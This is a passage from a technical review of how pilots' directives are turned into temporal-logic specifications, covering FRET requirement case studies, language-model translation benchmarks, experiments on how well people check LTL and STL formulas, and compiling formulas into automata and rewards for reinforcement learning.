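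In an earlier set of slides, *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, Mavridou checked three interpretations of a requirement against Lockheed Martin's model of the autopilot, and the model satisfied none of them. Mavridou then used the counterexamples to write a version in which the response comes "after 1 step", and calls it very different from the original. The word "after" is easy to misread. In FRETISH, "after 1 step satisfy *pullup*" forbids a pull-up at the trigger and one step later, and requires it two steps later, so an autopilot that pulled up at once would violate the requirement.

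FRET's simulator exposed a similar problem in another requirement from the set. If the aircraft is banked more than 30 degrees when roll hold engages, the autopilot must set its target to 30 degrees in the same direction. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, first wrote this with an "if" condition. In the simulator, they made the condition true for two steps in a row and the response true only for the first, and the requirement still held. They wanted the response every time, so they rewrote the requirement as an implication that applies at every step. They then noticed that "engagement" referred to a mode they had not made explicit, and wrote a third version that applies at the moment the aircraft enters roll hold.

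The model violated that version too, because it set the target to the bank angle from one step earlier. The team could prove a fourth version that described this behaviour, but that version no longer contained the 30-degree limit. They concluded that the model was probably wrong.

In the tutorial's altitude hold example, the FRETISH version is stricter than the English requirement, which the tutorial doesn't point out. The English requirement is to maintain altitude "whenever altitude hold is selected", and the FRETISH version is "if *altitude_hold_selected*", the autopilot "shall always satisfy *maintain_altitude*". FRET's formula for a trigger with "always" would require the autopilot to maintain altitude for the rest of the run, even if the pilot deselected altitude hold a minute later. Using a scope, "in *altitude_hold* mode", would avoid this.

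Requirements that are fine individually can also conflict. One requirement sends the same obstacle-avoiding autopilot from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. Another sends it from transition to normal operation when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. These conditions can all hold at once, but the autopilot can't be in two states. Mavridou and colleagues found the conflict when a model checker returned a counterexample, and fixed it by adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement. FRET can now check for such conflicts without a model of the system.

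The team captured 69 of the 74 requirements in the set. Two of the five they left out were so unclear that even their control engineer couldn't interpret them. Another had a condition that must persist for ten seconds, which FRETISH did not support at the time.

### What authoring costs

*FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) applies FRET to the software controller for an airliner-type turbofan engine. An aerospace company supplied the case, including 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases. The researchers met with the company's scientists for an hour each month for ten months, and held extra meetings when needed.

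The first translation followed the English almost word for word, so phrases such as "sensor faults" became propositions. Working out what those phrases meant added 28 more detailed requirements, bringing the total to 42. The English gave three examples of "control objectives", and these turned out to be the only ones. The discussions also revealed a condition, missing from the English, on when each requirement starts and stops applying.

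The phrase "while tracking pilot commands" took particular effort to formalize. Part of the final condition is *pilotInput* => *setThrust* = *V2*, meaning that if there is pilot input, the thrust setting is V2. But an implication is true whenever its first half is false, so this part also holds when there is no pilot input, the case a separate requirement was supposed to cover. The company's scientists, who had checked the detailed requirements for errors, called FRETISH much clearer than the English and FRET very easy to use, though they already knew other formal tools.

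The 2025 extension of FRET took a similar effort. Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours over several months discussing 21 requirements with RTX, an aerospace group, for a system that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. That is nearly an hour and a half per requirement, even with a partner that had expertise in formal logic. Some of the English had to be corrected as well as translated. One requirement was for the system to detect a runway incursion with a probability greater than "0.99%", which became 0.9999 in FRETISH. RTX said the learning period was short, but that conditions and modes require a deeper understanding than a novice's intuition provides. The extension adds a "whenever" condition for requirements that apply at every moment when something is true, so users can choose explicitly between "upon" and "whenever".

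Much of this effort goes into finding out what the requirement is, which would be necessary with any notation. Learning the notation seems to be quicker. Giannakopoulou and colleagues found that developers on a NASA mission needed help at first but soon became effective because their requirements followed recurring patterns. The Lockheed Martin set needed only 7 of the 112 templates FRET had at the time, and a plain "shall always satisfy" covered three-quarters of the requirements.

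Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, drew lessons from four projects: the engine controller, a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robot arm for grasping spent rocket stages. FRETISH could express every requirement in three of them, and 121 of the 142 for the ventilator. The researchers wanted to write "for every sensor", which FRETISH doesn't support. They also found "in mode X" easy to write but "switch to mode Y" awkward, because it needs an extra variable. The engine requirements repeated definitions many times, so changing one meant editing several sentences by hand.

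FRET was valued most as an aid to discussion. Its diagrams and explanations helped the engineers think about their own systems differently. But a requirement that people agreed on could still be wrong. In the grasping project, monitors that the team wrote from the requirements revealed bugs in the requirements themselves.

### Missions planned on screen

Many drone missions consist of places and time windows, which are easier to mark on a map than to describe in a sentence. *Fly-by-Logic* (Pant, Quaye and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for people who operate fleets of multi-rotor drones in cities. The operator plans a mission in a simple user interface, and the tool translates it into STL and plans flights designed to satisfy the formula.

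Suppose a drone must reach a rooftop between 30 and 60 seconds after launch and stay out of a no-fly zone for the whole 90-second flight. With *r* for "at the rooftop" and *n* for "in the no-fly zone", the STL is

F[30,60]*r* ∧ G[0,90]¬*n*.

The operator only has to supply two areas and two time windows. A traffic-management concept from NASA and the FAA also uses areas and time windows, since operators would reserve a volume of airspace for a set period.

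An interface like this can prevent many logical errors because it offers a limited set of mission types, but that limit also makes some directives impossible to enter. A pilot could easily draw zone Z, but could enter "stay high until past B" only if the interface had a control that links an altitude to an event. Pant and colleagues demonstrated their tool on one mission.

### Translation by language models

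A language model can translate a directive in the pilot's own words into a temporal logic formula. To measure accuracy, researchers compare the model's formula with a reference formula for the same sentence. The most meaningful test is equivalence, in which a program checks whether exactly the same trajectories satisfy both formulas. For example, G¬*z* and ¬F*z* look different but are equivalent, so either would count as correct.

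*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* applied this test to three sets of instructions in November 2026. The table shows one run each of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the average of three runs of the paper's own, much smaller translator.

| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 for a robot, with place and object names not fixed in advance | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
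| 1,992 with nested formulas of shapes missing from the small translator's training data | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover with 36 fixed propositions | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The small translator runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so a robot can use it without a network connection. For two of the three sets, it builds the formula from its answers to fixed questions, such as whether the robot must never go to a certain place. The formula is always well-formed, but it can't be correct if the questions don't cover what the user meant.

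Even at the best score, about 17 of the 599 rover commands and about a quarter of the nested formulas are wrong. A language model had paraphrased the rover commands, so they may be tidier than what people would type. According to the paper, instructions written by humans are scarce.

High accuracy scores can also cover only part of the translation task. A translator must get the operators right and also connect each phrase to a proposition that exists in the actual system, a step researchers call *grounding*. In tests by *GinSign* (2025), two earlier translators, NL2TL and Lang2LTL, got the operators right 95 to 100% of the time. When the propositions also had to be right, Lang2LTL's accuracy fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue, and 39% for a warehouse. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found the same weakness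 in several other systems. In the descent directive, a translator could get every operator right and still choose the lasting *pastB* where the speed clause needs the momentary *b*.

STL adds numbers and units. In an example from Ye, Li and colleagues' *ReasonSTL* (2026), "10,000 ft", "200 knots" and "within half an hour" become 3,048 metres, 102.89 metres per second and 1,800 seconds. Their system uses a language model to work out the formula's structure and ordinary software to do the conversions. Their *format accuracy* score checks only the structure, so a floor of 300 ft in place of 3,000 would still pass. Their *formula accuracy* score also checks the quantities and numbers, but it compares how the formulas are written, so it can reject a correct formula written differently, which is why they added human checks.

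As with the pull-up requirement, Ye and colleagues had to decide whether "rises above" describes a state or the moment of crossing a threshold. In their data, the phrase counts as a crossing only if the requirement explicitly describes the change.

### Catching a wrong translation

Software can check whether a formula is grammatical, whether any trajectory satisfies it and whether it rules anything out. These checks miss most errors of meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86% of a translator's formulas passed all three checks but only 28% matched the intended meaning, so at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong. The older language models used for comparison got at most 15% right.

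Translating the formula back into English lets the author check it. FRET does this with fixed templates. If an engineer had written G(*h* U *b*) for the altitude floor, a faithful paraphrase would be "at every moment, the aircraft must stay at or above 3,000 ft until it next passes B". A pilot might well notice that this never allows a descent. A language model can also write the paraphrase, but it should be given only the formula, because it may repeat what the pilot said if it is also given the original directive.

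Translating into FRETISH first may also help, because an engineer can read the intermediate sentence. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues report that this significantly improved translation in one of their projects, but give no figure. The gains of 18 to 43% they cite from intermediate steps come from work on translating program code.

Example trajectories show specification writers what a formula allows. English and Walker include sample trajectories in their benchmark for checking formulas. A tool could also use them to clarify what a pilot means. Suppose a language model produces both *h* U *b* and *h* W *b* for the altitude floor. Software can search for a trajectory that satisfies only one of them, such as one in which the aircraft circles at 4,000 ft and never reaches B. The pilot then says whether that flight is acceptable, which eliminates one formula. For the pull-up requirement, run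 A would distinguish "whenever" from "when it becomes true".

This method works only if the candidates differ. If every candidate omits the requirement to descend after B, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

### Evidence on pilots as authors

Most of the evidence on writing specifications comes from engineers and researchers. A control engineer, a requirements expert and a verification expert worked on the Lockheed Martin problems. The engine company's scientists and the RTX partner already knew formal methods. The sentences in the language-model benchmarks are mostly generated or paraphrased, although Ye and colleagues also had people write roughly 200 requirements from scratch.

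In these studies, pilots mainly contribute knowledge. Their experience helped Shoouri and colleagues set the bounds for the landing specification, but the researchers wrote the formula themselves. Fly-by-Logic is meant for operators, but a demonstration on one mission doesn't show how often operators would get a specification right.

The results from engineers probably apply in part to pilots. Pilots would find it easier than engineers to say what "tracking pilot commands" means, but harder to specify triggers and scopes, which even the RTX partner considered hard for a novice. When a pilot says "pull up when you're too close", the "when" could mean "whenever" or "as soon as", and the pilot may never have had to decide which.

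## How well people check specifications

Pilots who can't write a formula might still be able to check whether one written by an engineer or a language model matches what the pilots intended. Engineers call this *validation*, and they use *verification* for checking that a system meets its specification. Software can do much of the verification, but validation needs a person because only the author of a directive knows what it was supposed to mean.

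Researchers often assume that people are good at checking specifications. Raha (2022), for example, describes LTL formulas as "typically easy to interpret by human users". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for the evidence behind such claims. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented formal specifications as something people can interpret. Three of the 25 cited social science in support, but none tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

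### Judging whether a specification guarantees a win

Siu, Leahy and Mann, who work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, then ran a test themselves. They asked 62 adults to judge STL specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

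- valid, because every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Most of the 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Everyone first received an explanation of STL notation and practice questions with feedback. They earned more money for more correct answers.

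On average, participants got 13.6 of 30 questions right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, a decision tree, and a text version that replaced the symbols with English, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The English explanations that tools such as FRET provide may therefore not help people find a formula's mistakes, even if people like them.

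The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, though all were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols. The formula for the descent directive has about 30, counting each bracket and number as one symbol.

Participants were biased towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about specifications that allowed a loss, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose a specification requires the blue team to bring the flag home within 30 steps and to avoid red players for the first 20. A plan that runs into a red player at step 25 satisfies this specification but loses. Someone checking it could easily picture a winning plan that avoids red players the whole way, and approve the specification without considering the losing one.

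Approving a bad specification is the more dangerous error for an aircraft, because it permits flights that the pilot meant to forbid. Rejecting a good one wastes some time.

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, although the correlation between familiarity and score was only 0.28. They were also very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right, so an expert's confidence in a formula is poor evidence that it is correct. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

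### Building trajectories before answering

A year later, another Lincoln Laboratory team that included Siu tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. For *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 participants for a simpler game. A single blue player wins by reaching a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player, and the red players again stay still. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The specifications were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols, but used only "always" and "eventually", not "until".

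A control group only answered the questions. The other participants first had to build trajectories on the screen. They needed three that satisfied the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before they could answer "invalid". Some of these participants also received feedback from a monitor, which rejected any trajectory that broke the specification.

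| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.453). With only around 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but any such benefit took nearly twice the time to achieve.

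The exercise may explain the result, because building three winning trajectories doesn't prove that a specification is valid, while a single losing one proves that it is invalid. In the flag example above, anyone could build three safe, winning plans and then answer "valid". Consistent with this, Hurley and colleagues found that participants who misjudged an invalid specification were more likely to have built trajectories that satisfied it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but missed that the specification also allowed a losing trajectory.

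In the group without feedback, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some missed a time limit by one step, and others left out whole parts of the specification.

One participant took a better approach, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught and asking whether the specification would stop it. The same approach would show that the descent directive doesn't actually require a descent, because an aircraft trying to frustrate the pilot could comply by staying high.

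Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for such cases by generating trajectories that only just satisfy the specification. This would find an aircraft that skims the edge of zone Z, but it might miss the one that never descends, because at 3,600 ft that aircraft is well above the altitude floor.

The rise from 45% in 2023 to 65% in 2024 does not show that people improved. Participants chose from three possible answers in 2023 and two in 2024, so guessing would score 33% and then 50%. They beat guessing by 12 points in 2023 and 15 in 2024. In 2023, someone who recognised a specification as invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit. The 2024 results also leave out eight people who gave up, and the two studies used different games and specifications.

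The 2024 experiment did not reproduce two of the earlier findings. Participants were about as accurate on invalid specifications as on valid ones, and familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference, although only seven participants had much familiarity with them. The bias towards approval may therefore depend on how the experimenters asked the question. Hurley and colleagues still consider an accuracy of 60 to 70% unacceptable for most operational uses.

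### Recurring misreadings of LTL

Someone who understands every operator could still fail the Lincoln Laboratory tasks, because the tasks require thinking about every possible trajectory. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked the more basic question of whether people understand the operators. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it.

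In one study, students and researchers translated short formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) into English, and English sentences into formulas. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, extended the tests to more groups, including people attending a symposium on a version of LTL for finite trajectories. That version suits flight recordings, which are also finite.

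| Group | Study | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 2022 | 23% | 47% |
| 11 students on the same course a year later | 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or met LTL | 2022 | 15% | 28% |
| Engineering students before a lecture on LTL | follow-up | 48% | 66% |
| The same course after the lecture | follow-up | 39% | 63% |
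| Computer science students, 2023 and 2024 | follow-up | 16% and 16% | 21% and 25% |
| Symposium attendees | follow-up | 20% | 34% |

The questions varied between groups, so the table can't be used to rank the groups. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than describing them, which supports having pilots check formulas that somebody else has written. This approach has limits, though, because people who work with temporal logic still misdescribed about one short formula in six.

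Several mistakes kept recurring, and each could affect the descent directive.

Some readers mistake "until" for weak until, and so think that *h* U *b* is true on a flight that stays high forever and never passes B. In the 2022 study, half of the group of 57 students and nine of the group of 11 made this mistake when describing formulas.

Other readers treat "until" as a switch, thinking that the first condition must become false when the second becomes true. On this reading, *h* U *b* requires the aircraft to be below 3,000 ft as it passes B, so the reader would see no need for a separate clause about descending. Some English uses of "until" encourage this mistake. One example in *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) is a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination, which suggests that the motor then stops. Another is a robot that won't leave its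 dock until its battery is full, which doesn't suggest that it leaves at that moment.

**Leaving out "always"** was the most common mistake in writing formulas. Without its outer G, the speed clause becomes *b* → G[60,120](|*V* − 140| ≤ 5), which applies only if the aircraft is passing B at the first moment of the trajectory. The mistake is also common among users of an online tutor for LTL. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that they got 23% of 2,261 questions wrong, and that the largest group of wrong answers, 29%, came from assuming an "always" that wasn't there.

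One mistake is to treat "eventually" as "the first time". An engineer who wants the aircraft to pass B exactly once might write F(*b* ∧ XG¬*b*), which means "it passes B at some point and never again". But an aircraft that passes B five times also satisfies this formula, on the fifth pass. The correct version, ¬*b* U (*b* ∧ XG¬*b*), rules out any earlier pass. Some of the researchers made the same mistake about a red light that should come on exactly once.

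Finite recordings can also cause mistakes, because "next" usually requires a next step and the last sample has none. The "never after" pattern from the missions for uncrewed aircraft, G(*p* → XG¬*q*), therefore fails on any recording that ends while *p* is true, even if the aircraft did nothing wrong.

### Reading restricted English

The most favourable results come from HanforPL, a language that resembles FRETISH. Engineers in the car industry use it to write requirements in fixed English sentence patterns, each of which corresponds to a formula. In *Systematic adaptation and investigation of the understandability of a formal pattern language* (Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, 2024), 36 participants, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, read 17 of these patterns. For each pattern, they judged whether each of four diagrams of a system's behaviour over time satisfied the requirement.

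The 26 people with no training in the language were right 75% of the time and the ten with some training 79% of the time, but the difference was not significant. Random guessing would score 50%. The researchers had filled the survey with awkward cases, so these figures probably understate how well people read ordinary requirements. In a second experiment with 163 participants, mainly students, those who saw the same wording answered 76% of all questions correctly and 86% of the questions about common cases.

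These scores are consistent with the ones from Lincoln Laboratory, because Henkel and colleagues set an easier task. They showed people one behaviour at a time and asked whether the specification allowed it, while Siu and colleagues asked whether anything the specification allowed could go wrong. The text format in Siu's study also used English, but participants still did poorly with it.

One pattern begins "once R becomes satisfied", and its formula applies only when R changes from false to true. If R was already true at the start of the diagram, it had not changed, but most people assumed that it had just become true. Only 11 to 17% of the engineers answered these questions correctly. A simulation that starts with the aircraft already past B would cause the same confusion. Most readers would expect the speed limit to apply a minute later, but the formula would not require it.

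About a third of the engineers also misread "If R holds, then S holds as well", thinking that S without R broke the requirement. By the same reasoning, "if the landing gear is down, the speed is below 150 knots" would forbid flying below 150 knots with the gear up.

The researchers tried to repair ten of the patterns by changing a few words, and overall accuracy rose from 76% to 80%. In one pattern, they replaced "afterwards" with "immediately" to show that the response must follow without a gap. Correct answers about one diagram jumped from 16% to 83%, but correct answers about another fell from 86% to 61%, because the new wording left it unclear whether "immediately" counted from the beginning or the end of the triggering condition. Small changes in wording can therefore matter a great deal, even though the broad choice between formula, text and tree made no difference in the 2023 experiment,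 and testing a new wording on readers is the only way to know whether it helps.

Experience with formal logic correlated strongly with the engineers' scores (0.65) and weakly with the students'. Experience in requirements engineering did not significantly predict either group's scores, so working with written requirements apparently doesn't teach people to read them by their exact formal meaning.

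Patterns also seem to help people write specifications. In an experiment by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 215 people wrote compliance rules in one of several languages, and the rules written with patterns were correct more often than those written in LTL.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

People can judge one behaviour at a time, instead of a whole formula, when they are shown trajectories on which candidate formulas such as *h* U *b* and *h* W *b* disagree. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called PICK. A language model proposes candidate formulas, typically about four, and PICK merges any that are equivalent. The user then accepts or rejects example traces, two at a time, and PICK drops a formula once it has disagreed with two of the user's judgements. The process ends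 when one formula is left and the user has accepted at least one trace that satisfies it, or when no formulas are left.

If no formulas are left, either the language model never proposed the right one or the user's judgements were inconsistent. Finding either problem before flight is useful.

In tests on LTL, novices who used PICK were as accurate as participants with relevant training. According to slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 judgements for sets of three to nine candidate formulas. The candidates were realistic because they came from people's answers in the misconception studies. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on five sets of real safety-critical requirements. Their translations were 1.57 times as accurate as the best earlier tools' and reduced manual checking by a factor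 of up to 10.8.

This seems to conflict with Hurley and colleagues' 2024 Lincoln Laboratory experiment, in which working with example trajectories did not help. The results probably differ because of who chose the examples. Participants in that experiment had to invent their own, and people tend to think of sensible ones. PICK computes its examples, so they can include cases that nobody would think of.

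PICK has so far handled LTL but not STL, so the speed clause would first have to be converted to plain LTL using the timer. The examples also have to be easy to judge. An LTL trace is a short row of labels, while a descent involves position, altitude and speed over several minutes. A map with an altitude profile would probably suit a pilot better than a list of labels, though a brief violation could be hard to see on it.

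### Would pilots do better?

These experiments recruited members of the public, students, engineers and logicians. The Lincoln Laboratory tasks were grid games whose rules the participants had just learned, whereas a pilot who checks the descent directive already knows what a good descent looks like. Hurley and colleagues think people who know the task would make more useful participants. Pilots also spend much of their training on what could go wrong, which is similar to imagining the "suicidal" robot.

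But knowing the subject can make people read less carefully. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments on computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a specification referred to things in the real world, the participants relied on their knowledge of those things instead of the logic. A pilot who reads *h* U *b* knows that aircraft descend after a waypoint like B, and may not notice that the formula doesn't require it. The experiments also found that years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, so a short course for pilots might not be enough.

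Pilots may also have stronger reasons to approve a formula than participants in the 2023 experiment, where half of the specifications were valid. If 95 of every 100 formulas that reach a pilot were correct, a pilot who approved all of them would be right 95% of the time but catch none of the mistakes. Higher stakes might make pilots more careful, but after dozens of correct formulas in a row, they would have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

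Pilots could also approve a specification that is too strict. The landing specification drew partly on pilots' experience, yet two real crews broke its speed bound. Replaying recordings of ordinary flights revealed this problem. The Lincoln Laboratory experiments would not have caught it, because participants judged only whether a specification allowed too much. A pilot's review should therefore include normal flights that the formula should accept as well as bad ones it should reject.

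Checking also takes time. Hurley and colleagues' participants spent about two minutes on each specification, or about four if they had to build trajectories. That is acceptable when a planner is preparing the day's mission on the ground. But at 140 knots, an aircraft ten miles from B gets there in a little over four minutes, and the pilot has other things to do. For directives that arrive in flight, it would be safer for people to check the sentence patterns beforehand, so that the pilot only has to confirm the altitude, speed and waypoint name.

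## Compiling a formula into an automaton and a reward

Once the pilot and the engineer agree on a formula, the engineer can use it to train a policy. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the Markov decision process, attach rewards to the combination, and run a standard learning algorithm. The automaton preserves the formula's meaning exactly, but the rewards may not preserve it.

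### An automaton for the descent directive

Without the speed clause, the descent directive is (*h* U *b*) ∧ G¬*z*, which means the aircraft must stay at or above 3,000 ft until it passes B and must never enter zone Z. Its automaton has three states, "before B", "after B" and "violated". It starts in "before B" and updates its state at every time step according to which propositions are true.

| Current state | True at this step | Next state |
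|---|---|---|
| before B | *z* | violated |
| before B | *b* but not *z* | after B |
| before B | *h* only | before B |
| before B | none of the three | violated |
| after B | *z* | violated |
| after B | anything without *z* | after B |
| violated | anything | violated |

The row for passing B applies at any altitude, because *h* U *b* requires *h* only up to the step before *b*. For Karaman and Frazzoli's stricter "until", an engineer would change that row so that passing B below 3,000 ft leads to "violated".

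The automaton also needs a rule for which runs succeed, usually *Büchi acceptance*. Some states are accepting, and a run succeeds if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here only "after B" is accepting. An aircraft that circles forever at 4,000 ft never leaves "before B", so it fails, as the strong until requires. If "before B" were accepting too, the same table would describe the weak until.

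A timer turns the speed clause into plain LTL, so the automaton can include it. The automaton then also moves from "after B" to "violated" if the speed is wrong while the timer reads between 60 and 120 seconds. But the system has to store the timer's reading, and counting in seconds splits "after B" into about 120 states.

Some formulas need a more elaborate automaton. FG*y*, with *y* for "in the holding pattern", means that the aircraft eventually enters the pattern and stays there for good. An automaton that only follows the labels can't determine whether the latest arrival is the final one. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) describes how a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton* solves this with a jump. The policy gets an extra action that moves the automaton to an accepting state without moving the aircraft. Taking this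 action in effect commits the policy to staying, because the run fails permanently if the aircraft later leaves the pattern. Every LTL formula has an automaton of this kind, though the descent directive doesn't need the jump.

### Giving the policy a memory

The *product* of the Markov decision process and the automaton is a larger decision process. Each of its states is a pair (*s*, *q*), where *s* is the state of the aircraft and *q* is the state of the automaton. Its transition probabilities are

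*P*((*s′*, *q′*) | (*s*, *q*), *a*) = *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) if the labels *L*(*s′*) take the automaton from *q* to *q′*, and 0 otherwise.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still uses this construction, with an extra case for jumps. It doesn't require knowing the probabilities, because the simulator moves the aircraft one step, the labelling program computes which propositions are true, and a table like the one above gives the next automaton state.

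Position, altitude and speed don't indicate whether the aircraft has overflown B or skirted it, so the policy needs *q* as an input too. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, prove that the best policy on the product needs no memory of the flight beyond *q* and achieves the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula on the original system.

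The aircraft therefore has to run the automaton and the labelling program in flight. If the labelling program fails to detect that the aircraft has passed B, the automaton stays in "before B" and the policy keeps holding 3,000 ft, and the pilot can't see why.

The reward must also depend on the memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows this with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, a task with the same formula as passing B exactly once. Suppose the reward depends only on the current move, and the score is the average reward per step over an endless run. A car that drives a loop forever without visiting the station gets the same average as a car that visits the station once and then drives that loop forever, so no such reward can distinguish the run that satisfies the formula from the one that doesn't.

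The memory comes from a *reward machine*, an automaton that outputs a numerical reward on each transition. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) credits the idea to Toro Icarte and colleagues and defines the machine as a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for the next state and a rule for the reward.

For the descent directive, an engineer might give a reward of one point for the move from "before B" to "after B". This trains the policy to reach B legally, but entering Z afterward doesn't reduce the reward. Giving a small reward at every step in "after B" fixes this, because entering Z ends those rewards.

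Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, keeps an estimate *Q*(*x*, *a*) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action *a* in product state *x*. After each step it makes the update

*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← *Q*(*x*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*x′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*x*, *a*)],

where *r* is the reward, *x′* is the next state, the maximum covers the actions *a′* available there, and α sets the size of the correction. At first only the steps in "after B" have any value. Over many flights the value spreads backwards to the last action before B, then to the action before that, and so on to the start.

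### How discounting picks the wrong route

Suppose the policy earns 0.01 points for each step in "after B" and the discount γ is 0.99. Rewards that continue forever then add up to 1, and a route that reaches B after *n* steps is worth 0.99ⁿ times its probability of success. Take two routes:

- a detour of 100 steps that always succeeds, worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37;
- a shortcut of 10 steps that drifts into Z half the time, worth 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.45.

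The best policy takes the shortcut and violates the directive on half of its flights. The shortcut is the better choice whenever it succeeds more than about 40% of the time.

Raising the discount to 0.993 makes the detour the better route. But if the shortcut succeeded 99% of the time, the discount would have to exceed 0.9998 for the detour to be better. The right discount depends on how risky the shortcut is, which is one of the things the policy is supposed to learn in training.

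Alur and colleagues prove that this problem has no general solution. Even for "eventually reach the goal", no single combination of reward and discount gives the right policy for every set of transition probabilities. For any combination, there is an environment in which the action certain to reach the goal takes so long that discounting removes almost all of its reward, so a quicker action that occasionally fails scores higher. The result holds even if the reward depends on the whole history of the flight, and a similar proof covers safety properties such as "never enter Z".

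Discounting can also favor the wrong policy for a patrol that must keep returning to a checkpoint. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, one option always works and returns to the accepting state every two steps. The other may fail at the start, but otherwise it stays in the accepting state. The formula only requires the aircraft to keep returning, so the reliable option is better. At a discount of 0.99, however, the risky option has a higher expected reward if it works more than 50.3% of the time. Raising the discount doesn't fix this, and lowering it enough to help would make the shortcut around Z even more attractive.

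### Repairs and their conditions

Voloshin and colleagues fix this with *eventual discounting*, which applies the discount only at steps where the automaton is in an accepting state. The time taken to reach B then does not reduce the return, so the detour is worth 1 and the shortcut 0.5.

Failed flights can still earn something. An aircraft that passes B correctly, flies on for 50 steps and then enters Z collects 0.39 points at a discount of 0.99. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best achievable probability of success by at most

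2 ln(1/γ) × *O*,

where *O* is the largest number of accepting steps that any policy averages on its failed flights. If *O* is 50, a discount of 0.99 gives a bound of about 1, which rules out nothing. A discount of 0.9999 gives 0.01. So the engineer needs some idea of how long a flight can go well before it goes wrong.

Shao and Kwiatkowska also discount accepting steps separately, but they keep an ordinary discount factor for other steps and set limits for both. Their proof sketch gives a formula for the ordinary factor, based on how many steps a run spends in accepting and non-accepting states before its outcome is settled. Taken literally, that formula gives exactly 0.99 for the two routes to B, which is too low. Their cruder version uses only the number of states and the smallest transition probability, and is much more conservative. With 1,000 states and a smallest probability of 0.01,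 it gives a factor of about 0.99999999, so a reward a million steps away counts almost as much as one now. In their small test, a factor of 0.9 failed to produce the best policy, while 0.99 and 0.995 both worked.

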